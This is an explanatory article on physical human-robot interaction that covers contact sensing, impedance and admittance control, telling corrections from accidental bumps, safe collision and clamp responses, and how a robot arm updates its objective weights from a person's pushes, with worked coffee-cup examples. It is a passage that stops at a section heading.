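# Learning what people want from physical contact with robots, and keeping that contact safe

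## Physical contact between people and robots: the basic ideas

Physical human–robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with contact between people and robots. It covers factory workers who steer a robot arm by hand, patients who practise walking inside a motorised leg brace, and experimental machines that help people eat or dress. One example illustrates most of the field's problems. A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee to a table, so high above the surface that the cup would break if it slipped. The person sitting beside the arm pushes it down by hand.

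Roboticists have mostly built arms that yield when a person pushes them and move back when the person lets go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that such arms ignore the most useful part of the push, which is evidence about how to do the task right. The person pushed because the robot was doing it wrong. A *physical correction* is a push, pull or twist that a person uses to change what a robot is doing because they want it done differently.

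### What the robot can sense

Nearly every robot arm measures the positions of its joints. A push affects these measurements only indirectly, by creating a difference between a joint's commanded and actual positions. Many newer arms also measure torque, the twisting load on each joint. Their torque sensors contain an elastic part that twists very slightly under load, and strain gauges convert the twist into a voltage.

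The raw torque reading combines the hand's push with the weight of the arm and the effort of moving it. The robot therefore uses a model of its own masses to compute the torque its motion should need, and subtracts that from the reading. The remainder must come from outside forces. If someone pushes with 10 newtons (roughly the weight of a litre of water) at right angles to the arm, half a metre from a joint, the remainder at that joint is 5 newton-metres. Arms without torque sensors can do a rougher version of this calculation with their motor currents. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) reviews these methods, which commercial arms from KUKA, Franka Emika and ABB were already using.

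A force sensor at the wrist measures three forces and three torques directly. It is the simplest way to detect a push on the gripper, but it does not detect a push on the robot's elbow.

Joint sensors can also show roughly where a person's hand is on the robot. In *UniTac*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to locate touches on a Franka arm from joint torques and positions alone, to within 8 centimetres on average. They collected the training data in 12 minutes, at ten points on a stationary arm, and the method handles one touch at a time. Better joint sensors help a great deal. In *Intrinsic Sense of Touch for Intuitive Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Iskandar, Albu-Schäffer and Dietrich (2024) used a redundant set of them to recognise letters and numbers that a person traced on the arm with a finger.

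Sensor skins are more precise. A 3D-printed curved patch in *Toward Geometry-Scalable Whole-Body Touch for Humanoids* (2026) located contact to about 6 millimetres. But covering a whole robot is expensive and takes a lot of wiring and calibration, and most commercial robots have no skin at all. The extra precision hardly matters for the coffee cup, since 8 centimetres is enough to tell the gripper from the forearm.

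Contact is harder to estimate from joint readings on a humanoid than on an arm bolted to a table, because a humanoid sways on its feet and pushes at quite different places can produce nearly the same readings. *SixthSense* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that can generate several plausible contacts for the same readings. Each estimate takes about 50 milliseconds to compute, and the reported force estimates lag the contact by half a second. That delay may be short enough for noticing that someone is pulling on an arm, but it is far too long for deciding how the arm should give way. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) still rates touch sensing over the arms, torso and lower body as considerably less mature.

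### Objectives, trajectories and policies

To benefit from the push, the robot also needs something it can revise. In the work of Losey and colleagues, this is the *objective* (many papers call it a reward function), which scores possible ways of doing the task and which the robot tries to maximise. The objective is built from *features*, which are measurable aspects of the task, such as path length or the cup's tilt and height above the table. Each feature has a *weight*, a number that sets how much it counts. The score is found by multiplying each feature by its weight, adding the results and subtracting a penalty for the person's effort, because a robot should not depend on being pushed.

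In an invented example, each feature ranges from 0 to 1. The direct path has a length of 0.4 and a height of 0.8, while a lower path has a length of 0.5 and a height of 0.2. If length has a weight of −1 and height a weight of 0, the direct path scores −0.4 and the lower one −0.5, so the robot takes the direct path and carries the cup high. If the weight on height changes to −0.5, the scores become −0.8 and −0.6, and the robot chooses the lower path without anyone having to redraw the path.

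A *trajectory* is the sequence of positions a robot plans to pass through or has passed through. The arm in this example computes the best-scoring trajectory and then follows it. Many newer robots instead use a *policy*, a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. The policy is often a neural network with millions of parameters, none of them labelled "height of the cup", so it is much less obvious what a push should change.

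### Yielding to a hand

Between the plan and the motors sits a controller, and the controller decides what the push feels like. The most common choice for robots that touch people is *impedance control*, which Neville Hogan set out in the 1980s. It makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path:

force = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

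K is the *stiffness*, the force with which the arm resists each unit of displacement. B is the damping, which resists differences in speed and keeps the arm from bouncing when the person lets go. With K at 200 newtons per metre, a steady push of 10 newtons moves the arm 5 centimetres, and with K at 2,000 the same push moves it 5 millimetres. The softer arm feels like a weak spring, easy to move at first and harder the further it goes, while the stiffer arm feels more like a heavy piece of furniture.

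Softness makes the arm less accurate, because the spring yields to any force, not only to a person's hands. If the mug is half a kilogram heavier than in the controller's model, the soft arm sags by about 2.5 centimetres. Joint friction causes similar errors, which is why Shan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Physical Interaction*, consider impedance control less suitable for tasks that need precise positioning.

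*Admittance control* runs the other way round. The robot measures the force and computes a motion, usually by simulating a light object and moving as that object would:

m × acceleration + b × velocity = measured force

Here m and b are the mass and damping of the imaginary object. With b at 50 newton-seconds per metre, a steady 10-newton push moves the arm at 20 centimetres per second, and when the push ends the arm slows to a halt. This version has no spring. One can be added, but *Towards Collaborative Drilling with a Cobot Using Admittance Controller* (2020) leaves it out because a spring would pull the arm back to where it started, making it harder for the person to position.

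In practice, the hardware often determines whether a robot uses impedance or admittance control. Impedance control has to command the torque at each joint, and most industrial robots accept only position or velocity commands. Abu-Dakka and Saveriano (2020) explain in *Variable impedance control and learning* that users of these robots add a force sensor and run admittance control instead. Keemink, van der Kooij and Stienen (2018), in *Admittance control for physical human–robot interaction*, find impedance control mainly on light, low-friction devices, and admittance control on heavy geared machines that a person could not otherwise move, including many wearable robots. An admittance-controlled machine can easily imitate a hard wall but has trouble feeling light, while the opposite is true of an impedance-controlled machine. Some robots combine the two methods. *Hierarchical Admittance-Impedance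 Control for Mobile Manipulator Load Transfer* (2026) describes wheeled robots with impedance control over the whole body and an admittance interface for the base.

### Three ways to treat a push

Neither controller settles what the push means. The difference shows when the person lets go of the arm.

A robot can treat the push as a *disturbance*, yielding or resisting without changing its plan. Designers disagree about whether it should yield or resist. Abu-Dakka and Saveriano describe a rule that stiffens a joint the further it strays from its path, so a person who pushes the cup down meets growing resistance. Losey and colleagues describe an earlier controller that softens as the person pushes harder. Either way, the cup returns to its original height once the person lets go, so they have to push again or hold on for the rest of the trip. This is the right response to an accidental bump,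 because a passer-by brushing the arm shouldn't change the robot's plan. According to Chen and colleagues, most humanoids respond to all contact this way.

The push can also trigger a *temporary handover* of control, in which the robot suspends its plan and follows the person's hand. When the person lets go, an arm in pure hand-guiding mode stays where they left it, while an arm in the middle of a task resumes its old plan and raises the cup just as before.

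Softening a robot's joints is not enough to hand control to a person, as *ReDex* (2026) shows with a robot hand that runs a learned policy. The policy keeps issuing new target positions, and even a soft joint keeps drifting towards them, against the person's correction. The system therefore replaces the targets of the fingers the person is correcting with those fingers' actual positions, while the other fingers carry on with the task. It also records the motion and fingertip forces during the handover for later use as training data.

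The robot can instead treat the push as *information about the objective*. It estimates the path the person wanted (the *intended trajectory*), compares that with its own, adjusts the weights and replans the rest of the trip. The cup then stays low after the person lets go. The change can also affect parts of the trip where the person never touched the robot. For example, an arm that someone has pushed closer to one table will also pass closer to the next.

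Some systems edit the path without changing any objective. In *MOMO* (2026), a sustained push first makes the arm yield more easily, then adds points to the stored path near the correction, leaving distant parts unchanged. This is predictable, but the person has to fix each stretch separately. In simulations by Losey and colleagues, in which the robot had to keep coffee away from a laptop, editing the path took more corrections and more effort than revising the objective.

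They also compared learning with plain impedance control on a real arm. Ten people corrected a robot that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. Participants pushed the learning robot less and for less time. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the robot that always went back to its plan. These differences are large, but the conditions favored the learning robot. The researchers told participants what the robot should do, only one weight needed changing in each task, and the robot already had the right feature on its list.

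People often correct robots. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), 120 people supervised a deliberately imperfect robot arm and could step in whenever they liked. They made 3,585 corrections in 7,435 episodes.

### Three loops at three speeds

A person and a learning robot affect each other through three cycles, and each can fail while the other two work properly.

The *force loop* is the fast exchange of force and motion between hand and arm, over milliseconds. This exchange can make the robot shake because, as Keemink and colleagues point out, two systems that are each stable alone can become unstable when joined. The risk rises when an admittance-controlled robot imitates a very light object and the person stiffens their arm. People tend to tense up when a machine starts to shake, which can make the shaking worse. Ferraguti, Talignani Landi and colleagues study this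 kind of instability in *A variable admittance control strategy for stable physical human-robot interaction*. A common safeguard is *passivity*, which means that the system never gives out more energy than it has stored or received.

The *learning loop* is the slower cycle in which the robot revises its objective or policy, over seconds to days. The cup-carrying arm does this during a 15-second task, while ReDex does it afterward from recordings. The danger is that the robot learns the wrong lesson. For example, someone who pushes the cup down will often tip it a little too, and a robot that learns from every part of the push may infer that they want the cup tilted.

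These two loops usually need separate systems. Large learned policies are too slow to regulate force, so engineers put them above a smaller, faster controller, as Shan and colleagues describe. A robot can therefore regulate force very well while pursuing a badly mistaken objective.

In the *adaptation loop*, the person changes their movement, effort or expectations. This can happen between one push and the next, or over weeks of rehabilitation. But people may adapt to a wrong idea of how the robot works. Participants in the ten-person study found the learning robot no more predictable than the ordinary one, and one said that a hard enough push sometimes made it "fall into another mode". Someone who believes that will push harder next time, and the robot will treat the extra force as evidence of a stronger preference. *Co-adaptation* occurs when the learning loop and the adaptation loop run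 at the same time, each changing what the other learns from.

### Who is touching whom

When a person touches a robot, they choose when to make contact and can usually let go, and the robot mainly has to interpret what they did. Contact may also pass through an object, as when a person and a robot carry a table together. *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Farajtabar and Charbonneau, 2024) classes this as indirect interaction.

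In some tasks, the robot is the one touching the person. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) lists feeding, dressing, bathing, ultrasound scanning and massage, and in all of these the person is largely passive. Limits on force and pressure matter most in these tasks, because the robot chooses where and how hard to press. A push from the person probably also means something different. Someone who shoves away a washing arm may be in pain, so the robot should back off first and revise its objective later, if at all.

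A robot worn on the body, such as an exoskeleton or a powered brace, is in contact with the wearer all the time. The wearer is always part of the force loop, so the controller has to cope with their limbs as they stiffen and relax. The survey recommends estimating the mechanical properties of the person as well as those of the machine. Constant contact also makes corrections harder to detect. With the coffee cup, the robot can compare a moment when someone is pushing with a moment when nobody is. An exoskeleton has to separate the correction from the wearer's weight, their muscle effort and their habit of leaning on the machine.

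## Deciding whether a push was deliberate

People push robots to correct them, but they also bump into them by accident, and robots run into people, so a robot should not learn from every contact. In the usual pipeline, set out by Haddadin and colleagues, the robot detects a contact, locates it, estimates its force, classifies it as deliberate or accidental, and then responds. The first three steps depend mostly on physics. Classification and response also depend on the task and on what the person is doing, and are much harder to get right.

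### Detecting the contact

To find the external torque, the robot has to calculate how much torque its own motion needs. The direct calculation uses each joint's acceleration, which arms typically don't measure. They can compute it from position readings, but this magnifies the sensor noise so much that Haddadin and colleagues consider the method unusable in practice.

The *momentum observer* avoids the problem by working with speeds. An arm's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and it changes only when a force acts. The robot keeps a running total of the momentum that its motors, gravity and friction should have produced. It compares this with the momentum it actually has, which it computes from the measured joint speeds. If the two differ, something outside the robot has pushed it. For each joint,

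r = K × (measured momentum − expected momentum)

Here r is the estimated outside torque and K is a gain that the designer picks. The robot includes r in the running total, so the estimate settles at the size of the push instead of growing for as long as the push lasts. With a perfect model,

rate of change of r = K × (true outside torque − r)

With K at 50 per second, r reaches 63% of a sudden, steady push after 20 milliseconds and 95% after 60. A larger K makes r respond faster but lets through more noise. Values between 25 and 75 per second were workable on the arm that Haddadin and colleagues tested.

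No model is perfect, so r is rarely zero even when nobody is touching the arm. For example, friction in the gears varies with load and temperature. A mug half a kilogram heavier than the model assumes, held half a metre from a joint, looks like a steady outside torque of about 2.5 newton-metres. Engineers therefore run the robot through its motions with nobody touching it, note the largest value of r at each joint, and set a threshold slightly above it. The robot misses any push that stays below the threshold.

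On one lightweight arm, Haddadin and colleagues used thresholds of 9 newton-metres for the two joints nearest the base, 4 for the next two and 1.75 for the last three. A push that produces 5 newton-metres, like the 10-newton push in the earlier example, would register at the third or fourth joint but not at the first or second. In *SafePR*, Mohammad, Habich and colleagues (2025) used joint angles and motor currents to estimate the forces on a parallel robot, in which several motor-driven legs move one platform. With nobody touching the robot, the estimate was off by up to 5 newtons during fast motion, so they set the threshold at 10 newtons.

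Better models allow a lower threshold. In *Sensorless contact wrench estimation for industrial robots*, Zhou (2026) trains a neural network on contact-free motion to predict the errors caused by friction and loose gears. Another option is to look only at fast changes in r, since model errors mostly change slowly. This makes the arm more sensitive to knocks, but it misses gentle, gradual pushes, which may be careful corrections. The robot can monitor both r and its fast changes at the same time.

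Even a good detector reacts too late to prevent the first part of a hard blow. When Haddadin and colleagues drove a robot arm into a crash-test dummy's head at 2 metres per second, the contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, and the torque estimate only began to rise after 5 milliseconds. Only limits on the robot's speed and mass can protect people from that kind of impact.

### Finding where and how hard

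A push loads only the joints between the point of contact and the robot's base. If someone blocks the arm at its fourth link, the fifth, sixth and seventh joints register no load from the contact. The last joint with a reading above its threshold therefore shows which link was pushed.

To find the contact point on that link, the robot works out the line along which the force acts. This line usually crosses the link's surface twice, once where a hand could be pushing and once where it could be pulling. Mohammad and colleagues assume a push, which is reasonable for collisions but less so for corrections, because people also pull the arm to correct it.

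Haddadin and colleagues located the contact of a 1-kilogram weight on a stationary arm to within about 1.2 centimetres. This is harder when the arm is moving or has cheaper sensors. In *Contact Localization for Robot Arms in Motion without Torque Sensing*, Liang and Kroemer (2020) used a neural network that detected contacts with 91.5% accuracy and located them with an average error of 3 centimetres.

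The robot needs to know where a push landed to calculate its force, because a torque of 5 newton-metres could come from 10 newtons at half a metre or 20 newtons at a quarter of a metre. When someone pushes near the base, too few joints carry the load for the robot to work out the whole force. Two simultaneous contacts blend into one reading, so if someone steadies the arm with one hand while pushing with the other, the robot can estimate a location where neither hand is.

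### Telling a correction from a bump

The force of an accidental bump tends to rise within milliseconds and end soon afterwards, and it often points against the arm's motion because the arm ran into something. A deliberate correction more often builds up over a few tenths of a second, lasts longer, and comes at a place that is easy to hold, such as the wrist. *Fast reprogramming and adaptive reproduction of contact-rich assembly* mentions earlier systems that rely on how quickly joint torque changes, or on the frequencies in the signal. Knowing what the person was doing also helps, since a hand reaching for the gripper suggests a correction and a turned back suggests an accident.

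None of these cues is reliable alone. In *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a person and a robot took a computer apart together, and the person used brief touches to steer the robot around an obstacle its camera could not see. One touch was deliberately strong and shifted the robot's path further than necessary. A classifier that treats short, hard contacts as accidents could have ignored these corrections.

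Deliberate contact is not always a correction. Benford, Garrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tangles* that collisions with robots in homes will be routine and sometimes intentional, as in children's play. A child who shoves a robot for fun means to push it, but isn't trying to change how it does its task.

Recent classifiers combine several cues. In *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control*, Jaszczuk, Perdikaris and Figueroa (2026) trained a neural network on the last 250 milliseconds of estimated force together with a 3D scan of the scene. They tested it on more than an hour of recordings in which three people pushed a Franka arm, hung loads on it or held their hands close without touching it. The network classified 91.9% of the 47,296 samples correctly, compared with 80.7% for a method that used force thresholds alone. The gap was widest for vertical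 pushes, which exert the same kind of force as a hung load. The network classified 91% of these correctly, and the threshold method 40%.

That is good evidence for adding a camera, but the network separates human pushes from carried weights, and the participants pushed on purpose, so its accuracy on accidental bumps could be quite different. *Real-Time Classification of Intentional and Unintentional Physical Contacts Using Joint Torque Patterns* (Human Robot Collaboration LAB, 2025) addresses the harder problem of telling deliberate contact from accidental contact. Its system feeds joint measurements from windows of about 200 milliseconds to a set of decision trees, whose votes determine the classification.

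A 250-millisecond window is a problem for safety because an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 12.5 centimetres in that time. A classifier can classify the contact before its window has filled with contact data, but it then has less data to use.

Deliberate contact is easier to recognise when people use a signal that rarely happens by accident, such as a double tap. *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* (2025) uses the robot's own joint sensors to recognise touch gestures. But people have to learn the gestures, and someone who sees a cup about to fall will probably just push.

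### What each mistake costs

In a hypothetical example, people touch a robot 100 times, making 90 deliberate corrections and 10 accidental contacts. Its classifier correctly identifies 95% of the corrections and 90% of the accidental contacts. On average, the robot learns from 85.5 corrections and 1 accidental contact, and ignores 4.5 corrections and 9 accidental contacts. Only about 1% of the contacts it learns from are accidental, but a third of those it ignores are corrections.

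The share of contacts that are accidental matters as much as the classifier. If the same robot works in a crowded corridor where 90 of the 100 contacts are accidental, it learns from an average of 9.5 corrections and 9 bumps. Nearly half the contacts it learns from are now accidental, even though the classifier's error rates haven't changed.

If a robot learns from an accidental push, the mistake can go unnoticed for a while. For example, if a passer-by knocks the arm downwards, the arm will carry later cups lower, and the person who eventually notices won't know why. If the robot ignores a deliberate correction, the person finds out immediately and can push again. But they will probably push harder and faster, which makes the second attempt look even more like a collision.

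For learning alone, then, it seems better to discard doubtful contacts. For safety, the robot should treat them as possible collisions, because if it mistakes a collision for a correction, it may continue its task while pressing against someone. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) points out that mistaking a person for an object is also dangerous, since the robot may then skip precautions it would take for a human.

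The robot can satisfy both demands by making the two decisions at different times. It should respond safely as soon as it detects a contact, and decide whether to learn from it when the contact ends and the force record is complete. It could also require the classifier's prediction to stay the same throughout the contact. *Quantifying Uncertainties of Contact Classifications in a Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023) describes earlier work that used successive predictions to measure uncertainty in this way.

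### Choosing a response

| Response | What the robot does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Brakes and holds its position | Keeps a trapped person trapped |
| Go limp | Supports its own weight and otherwise follows any force | Sinks if it holds a load heavier than its model assumes |
| Retreat | Backs away from the estimated force | Hits something behind it, or tightens a clamp |
| Yield | Gives way under impedance or admittance control | Keeps pressing on someone who cannot move away |
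| Learn | Revises its objective and replans | Adopts a preference that nobody has |

The simplest way to choose the robot's response is to base it on whether the contact was classified as accidental or deliberate. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021), the robot moves away after an accidental contact and yields after a deliberate one. *Research on Robot Collision Response Based on Human–Robot Collaboration* describes a scheme that varies the response with the angle between the collision force and the robot's velocity, without judging intent.

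A quick reaction reduces the force of a collision, at least with light robot arms. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008), in *Collision Detection and Reaction*, compared several reaction strategies on a test rig and evaluated impacts with people's arms and chests at up to 2.7 metres per second. The reactions kept contact forces far below dangerous levels. Humanoids have fewer safe options, because going limp or jumping back can make them fall. Vorndamme, Schappler and Haddadin (2017), in *Collision detection, isolation and identification for humanoids*, stress that the reaction has to keep the robot stable.

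### When a limb is trapped

Backing away can be the wrong response when two parts of the robot close on a hand. The parts press from opposite sides, and the robot senses only their combined effect at its joints, where the forces partly cancel. If it backs away from the force that remains, it may relieve one side of the hand while pressing harder on the other. It has to open the joint between the two parts instead.

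Mohammad and colleagues trained one neural network to tell clamps from collisions and another to identify which leg of the robot was clamping. The first recognised 80% of clamps and 85% of collisions, so one clamp in five would get the response meant for a collision. In an earlier trial, simply having the robot retreat reduced the clamping force but did not fully release the clamp.

Opening the joint did not always end the clamp right away either. In one test, the force fell almost to zero after about 100 milliseconds, then rose again, and the clamp lasted about 300 milliseconds in all. The researchers acknowledge that a person might not have had time to pull free. Across 72 collision and clamping tests against a fixed post, the robot ended collisions within 125 milliseconds but took up to 300 to release clamps, and longer for harder ones. The forces stayed within the permitted limits, but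 the post could not deform or flinch as a hand would.

The most useful safeguard is a second, higher force threshold that doesn't depend on the classifier. If the estimated force passes it, the robot stops its reaction and goes limp, on the assumption that the reaction is making things worse. Other robots could use the same rule, since it catches a wrong response whatever caused it.

### Why "stop" needs its own route

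A person also needs a way to stop the robot that doesn't depend on any of these estimates. Suppose a child walks under the arm while it is carrying hot coffee, and someone pushes the arm to stop it. The robot's objective contains only path length and the height of the cup. If the robot can treat the push only as evidence of what the person wants, the closest explanation it has may be that the cup should be lower, and it will then lower the coffee towards the child. More data or a better classifier would not fix this, because no weighting of path length and cup height means "stop".

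A stop command that went through the classifier would be subject to its delay and errors. With the invented figures above, the robot would fail to recognise one deliberate push in twenty. A stop button should therefore act directly on the low-level controller, and so should any push above a fixed force limit. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* cites ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots, as requiring that people have a means to stop the arm immediately. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues write that users feel safe when they can stop a moving robot naturally.

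The stop command should end the task but need not lock the joints, because a locked arm can hold a trapped hand in place. An ordinary robot arm can brake first and then let people move it by hand, but a humanoid needs a prepared stance that keeps it upright. The robot can still save the force record and ask later what was wrong, but it should not resume until someone tells it to. A force limit will sometimes stop the arm when a person pushed it roughly but only meant to correct it. Restarting takes a few seconds, which is acceptable for a stop that works even when the robot has misinterpreted everything else.

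## Turning a push into a change in the robot's objective

Once a robot has classified a push as a correction, it has to infer what the person wants changed. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) showed how a robot arm can do this during a task, and Losey and colleagues extended the method in 2021. Much of the later work keeps the outline of this method but interprets pushes more cautiously or replaces the original weighted sum of features with a neural network.

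### What the robot doesn't know

The method assumes that the person's objective has the form described earlier, a weighted sum of features minus a penalty for effort. The robot has the list of features but not the weights. If it also had the weights, it could compute the best motion without anyone needing to push it.

To learn the weights from a push, the robot needs a model of how people push. Bajcsy and colleagues model the person as *approximately maximising* their objective, an idea they take partly from cognitive science:

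probability of a push ∝ e^(value of the push)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A push's value is the total score for the rest of the task if the person makes that push now and the robot does everything right afterwards. The best push is the most likely, and a push worth one point less is about 2.7 times less likely. The model therefore allows for clumsy pushes but treats large mistakes as rare.

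Suppose the robot starts with a 10% belief that the person wants the cup low, and the person can either push down or leave the arm alone. If they want the cup low, pushing is worth 2 points more than doing nothing, so the formula gives an 88% chance of a push. If they don't, pushing is worth 2 points less, and the chance is 12%. One downward push raises the robot's belief from 10% to 45%, and a second raises it to 86%.

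Real people only partly behave this way. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* used its large set of corrections to compare two predictors of when people step in. One used only how close to optimal the robot's motion was, while the other also used information such as whether the arm was heading for the goal and whether its direction was steady. The second predicted interventions better, especially late in the task. Without optimality, it predicted later corrections less well, so people seem to respond to how good the motion is, along with other things. But the study defined "optimal" only by path length, while the model of Bajcsy and colleagues can include any feature on the robot's list, so the result is stronger evidence against a narrow version of the model than against the general idea.

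With this method, the robot also learns nothing when nobody pushes, even though someone who lets the arm carry coffee past a vase is probably happy with its distance from the vase.

### Making the problem small enough to solve

In its exact form, this is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden and has to be inferred from evidence. The robot can observe its own position and velocity, but it has to infer the weights from the person's pushes. An exact solution would give the best action for every belief the robot might hold about the weights, accounting for what it could still learn and what the person might do next.

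No robot can solve this problem exactly during a task. For a seven-joint arm with three features, the problem has 17 dimensions (seven joint positions, seven joint velocities and three weights). Losey and colleagues point out that solvers could not find exact solutions within a second even for a toy problem with four dimensions. The exact problem is still a useful standard for judging what is lost with each simplification.

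**Separating estimation from control.** The robot plans as if it will learn the true weights at the next time step. This lets it estimate the weights from the pushes so far, then separately find the best motion for that estimate. However, it never acts just to learn more. An arm unsure whether the person minds coffee near their laptop could pass a little closer to see whether they push it away, but a robot using this simplification won't try that. It also plans as if nobody will push it again, which is an advantage because it shouldn't count on the person to steer.

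The robot can keep only the most likely set of weights instead of a probability for every possible set, but it then loses track of how sure it is. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a cup near a laptop that is close to a table. Someone who pushes the arm away from the laptop also pushes it away from the table, so the robot learns to avoid both, although the person may not mind the cup crossing the table. A robot that tracked its uncertainty could be confident that it should avoid the laptop while remaining unsure about the table.

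Losey and O'Malley tracked the robot's uncertainty with a Kalman filter, a standard way of updating an estimate and its margin of error. In their simulations, the robot learned faster with the filter than with a single estimate, even though the simulated person gave biased corrections that broke the filter's assumptions. The robot could also use its uncertainty to stay away from the table when nobody was there to correct it.

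**Reasoning over whole trajectories.** To use the probability formula directly, the robot would have to compute the value of every possible push under every possible set of weights, and each value requires solving the rest of the task. Instead, the robot plans one trajectory from start to goal, treats the push as a sign that the person wanted a different one, and compares the two. The main drawback is that this method has no good way to represent preferences about timing, such as when someone holds the arm back because it is moving too fast. Bajcsy and colleagues say that such preferences would need a different approach.

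### From one push to a whole path

A push happens at one point, but the robot needs a complete intended trajectory to compare with its own. It builds one by spreading the push along the path:

intended trajectory = planned trajectory + μ × A⁻¹ × push

Each trajectory here is a list of waypoints, and the push is a list of the same length, with the measured force at the current waypoint and zeros everywhere else. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A links each waypoint to its neighbours, and multiplying the push by the inverse, A⁻¹, spreads it over those neighbours. On a real arm, the waypoints are joint angles and the force is the torque the push causes at each joint.

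Take a path with three waypoints between a fixed start and a fixed goal. If A penalises differences between neighbouring displacements, which Losey and colleagues call the velocity norm, then

A = [2 −1 0; −1 2 −1; 0 −1 2]

with semicolons separating the rows. The middle column of A⁻¹ is (0.5, 1, 0.5). A push that lowers the middle waypoint by 10 centimetres therefore lowers each of its neighbours by 5, and the bend has the shape of a tent. The 2017 version used accelerations instead, which gives a rounder bend.

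If the waypoints weren't linked, only the pushed one would move. The arm would jerk down to it and back up, which is rarely what someone wants.

The formula comes from earlier work in which the robot bent its path but didn't learn from the contact. Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, looked for a bend that followed the person's force while keeping the motion smooth. They assumed that the person would keep pushing with the same force for a while. They also fixed the first two and last two waypoints of the bent stretch so that the person would feel no sudden change in force at either end.

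*Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (2018) shows that a rule of this kind is one of a family of possible interpretations, so there is no single right way to spread a push. The choice affects how much the robot learns. In the three-waypoint example, the tent lowers the path's average height twice as much as moving the middle waypoint alone, so the robot learns twice as much about height from the same push.

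### The update

The robot now applies its model of the person to whole trajectories. It assumes that people are more likely to intend a trajectory that scores well and stays close to the robot's own. It also assumes that the weights it started with are roughly right, with a spread set by a number α. After an approximation that avoids adding up every path the person could have intended, the likeliest weights are the ones that maximise

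total of (score of intended trajectory − score of planned trajectory) − (distance from starting weights)² / 2α

where the total runs over all the corrections so far. The first part rewards weights that make the person's trajectories look better than the robot's, and the second part keeps the weights from running away. Setting the slope to zero gives the update:

new weights = old weights + α × (feature totals of intended trajectory − feature totals of planned trajectory)

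A feature total is the sum of the feature's values along the whole trajectory. If the intended trajectory is lower than the planned one, the weight on height falls. If a feature has the same total on both trajectories, its weight stays the same.

The *learning rate* α equals the spread in the starting assumption, so a designer who trusts the original weights should make it small. The update doesn't include the effort penalty, because that penalty doesn't depend on the weights.

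The update has no built-in stopping point, so if someone pushes down, the weight keeps falling until they are satisfied and let go. The robot also updates at every time step of a push and treats each step as separate evidence, so a push that lasts twice as long counts for roughly twice as much. Someone who pushes slowly and carefully may teach the robot more than they meant to. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) drops the assumption of separate evidence and interprets a series of corrections together.

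The robot changes the weight of every feature that differs between the two trajectories, including features the person altered by accident. Losey and colleagues therefore also tried a version that updates only one weight at a time.

### Two rounds with the coffee cup

The earlier invented example had a direct path (length 0.4, height 0.8) and a low path (length 0.5, height 0.2). This version adds a middle path (length 0.42, height 0.5). To keep the sums short, each path stays at one height, and its height total is the average over three waypoints. The learning rate is 1.

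The weight on length stays fixed at −1, and Losey and colleagues also keep it fixed in their simulations. Fixing it loses nothing, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which path is best. The weight on height starts at 0, so the robot takes the direct path.

In the first push, the person pushes down on the second waypoint hard enough to lower it by 0.3. The tent lowers the waypoints on either side by 0.15 each. The intended heights are 0.65, 0.5 and 0.65, which average 0.6, while the planned average was 0.8.

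new weight on height = 0 + 1 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.2

The middle path now scores best, so the robot drops to it. The cup is still too high for the person's taste.

The person pushes down a second time, with the same force, when the arm has reached the third waypoint. This waypoint is next to the fixed goal, so it moves less. It drops by 0.225, the second waypoint by 0.15, and the first by 0.075. The planned heights were all 0.5, and the intended ones average 0.35.

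new weight on height = −0.2 + 1 × (0.35 − 0.5) = −0.35

| | Weight on height | Direct path | Middle path | Low path | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any push | 0 | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.50 | Direct |
| After the first push | −0.20 | −0.56 | −0.52 | −0.54 | Middle |
| After the second push | −0.35 | −0.68 | −0.595 | −0.57 | Low |

The two pushes only had to indicate a direction, and the planner found the low path. The person never showed the robot that path, and both intended trajectories averaged well above 0.2.

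The second push also moved two waypoints that the arm had already passed. The robot can't go back and change that part of its motion, but the two waypoints still count in the comparison because only the start and the goal are fixed.

The learning rate strongly affects how much the robot's behavior changes after each push. At a rate of 2, the first push alone would have moved the weight to −0.4 and the robot to the low path, which would suit a person who wanted that path but not one who only wanted the cup a little lower. At 0.1, the robot would have needed four pushes like the first one to leave the direct path.

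### Replanning under the person's hand

After each update, a trajectory optimiser searches for the best path under the new weights, and the impedance controller's imaginary spring pulls the arm towards it. As the robot learns, the planned path moves towards where the person is pushing, so the resistance fades and they can feel that the correction has worked.

For this to happen, the robot has to plan from the original start of the task. Planning from the arm's current position would save computing time, but the planned path would always run through the person's hand, so the spring would never stretch and the person would feel no resistance. Losey and colleagues rejected this option because people need the resistance to judge where the robot is planning to go and whether to keep pushing. Moving the path while someone is holding the arm can also add energy to the arm, which makes it harder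 to keep the person and robot stable together.

If the weights never change, the method becomes ordinary impedance control, or path bending if the robot adopts the intended trajectory as its plan.

### Why the lesson reaches the second table

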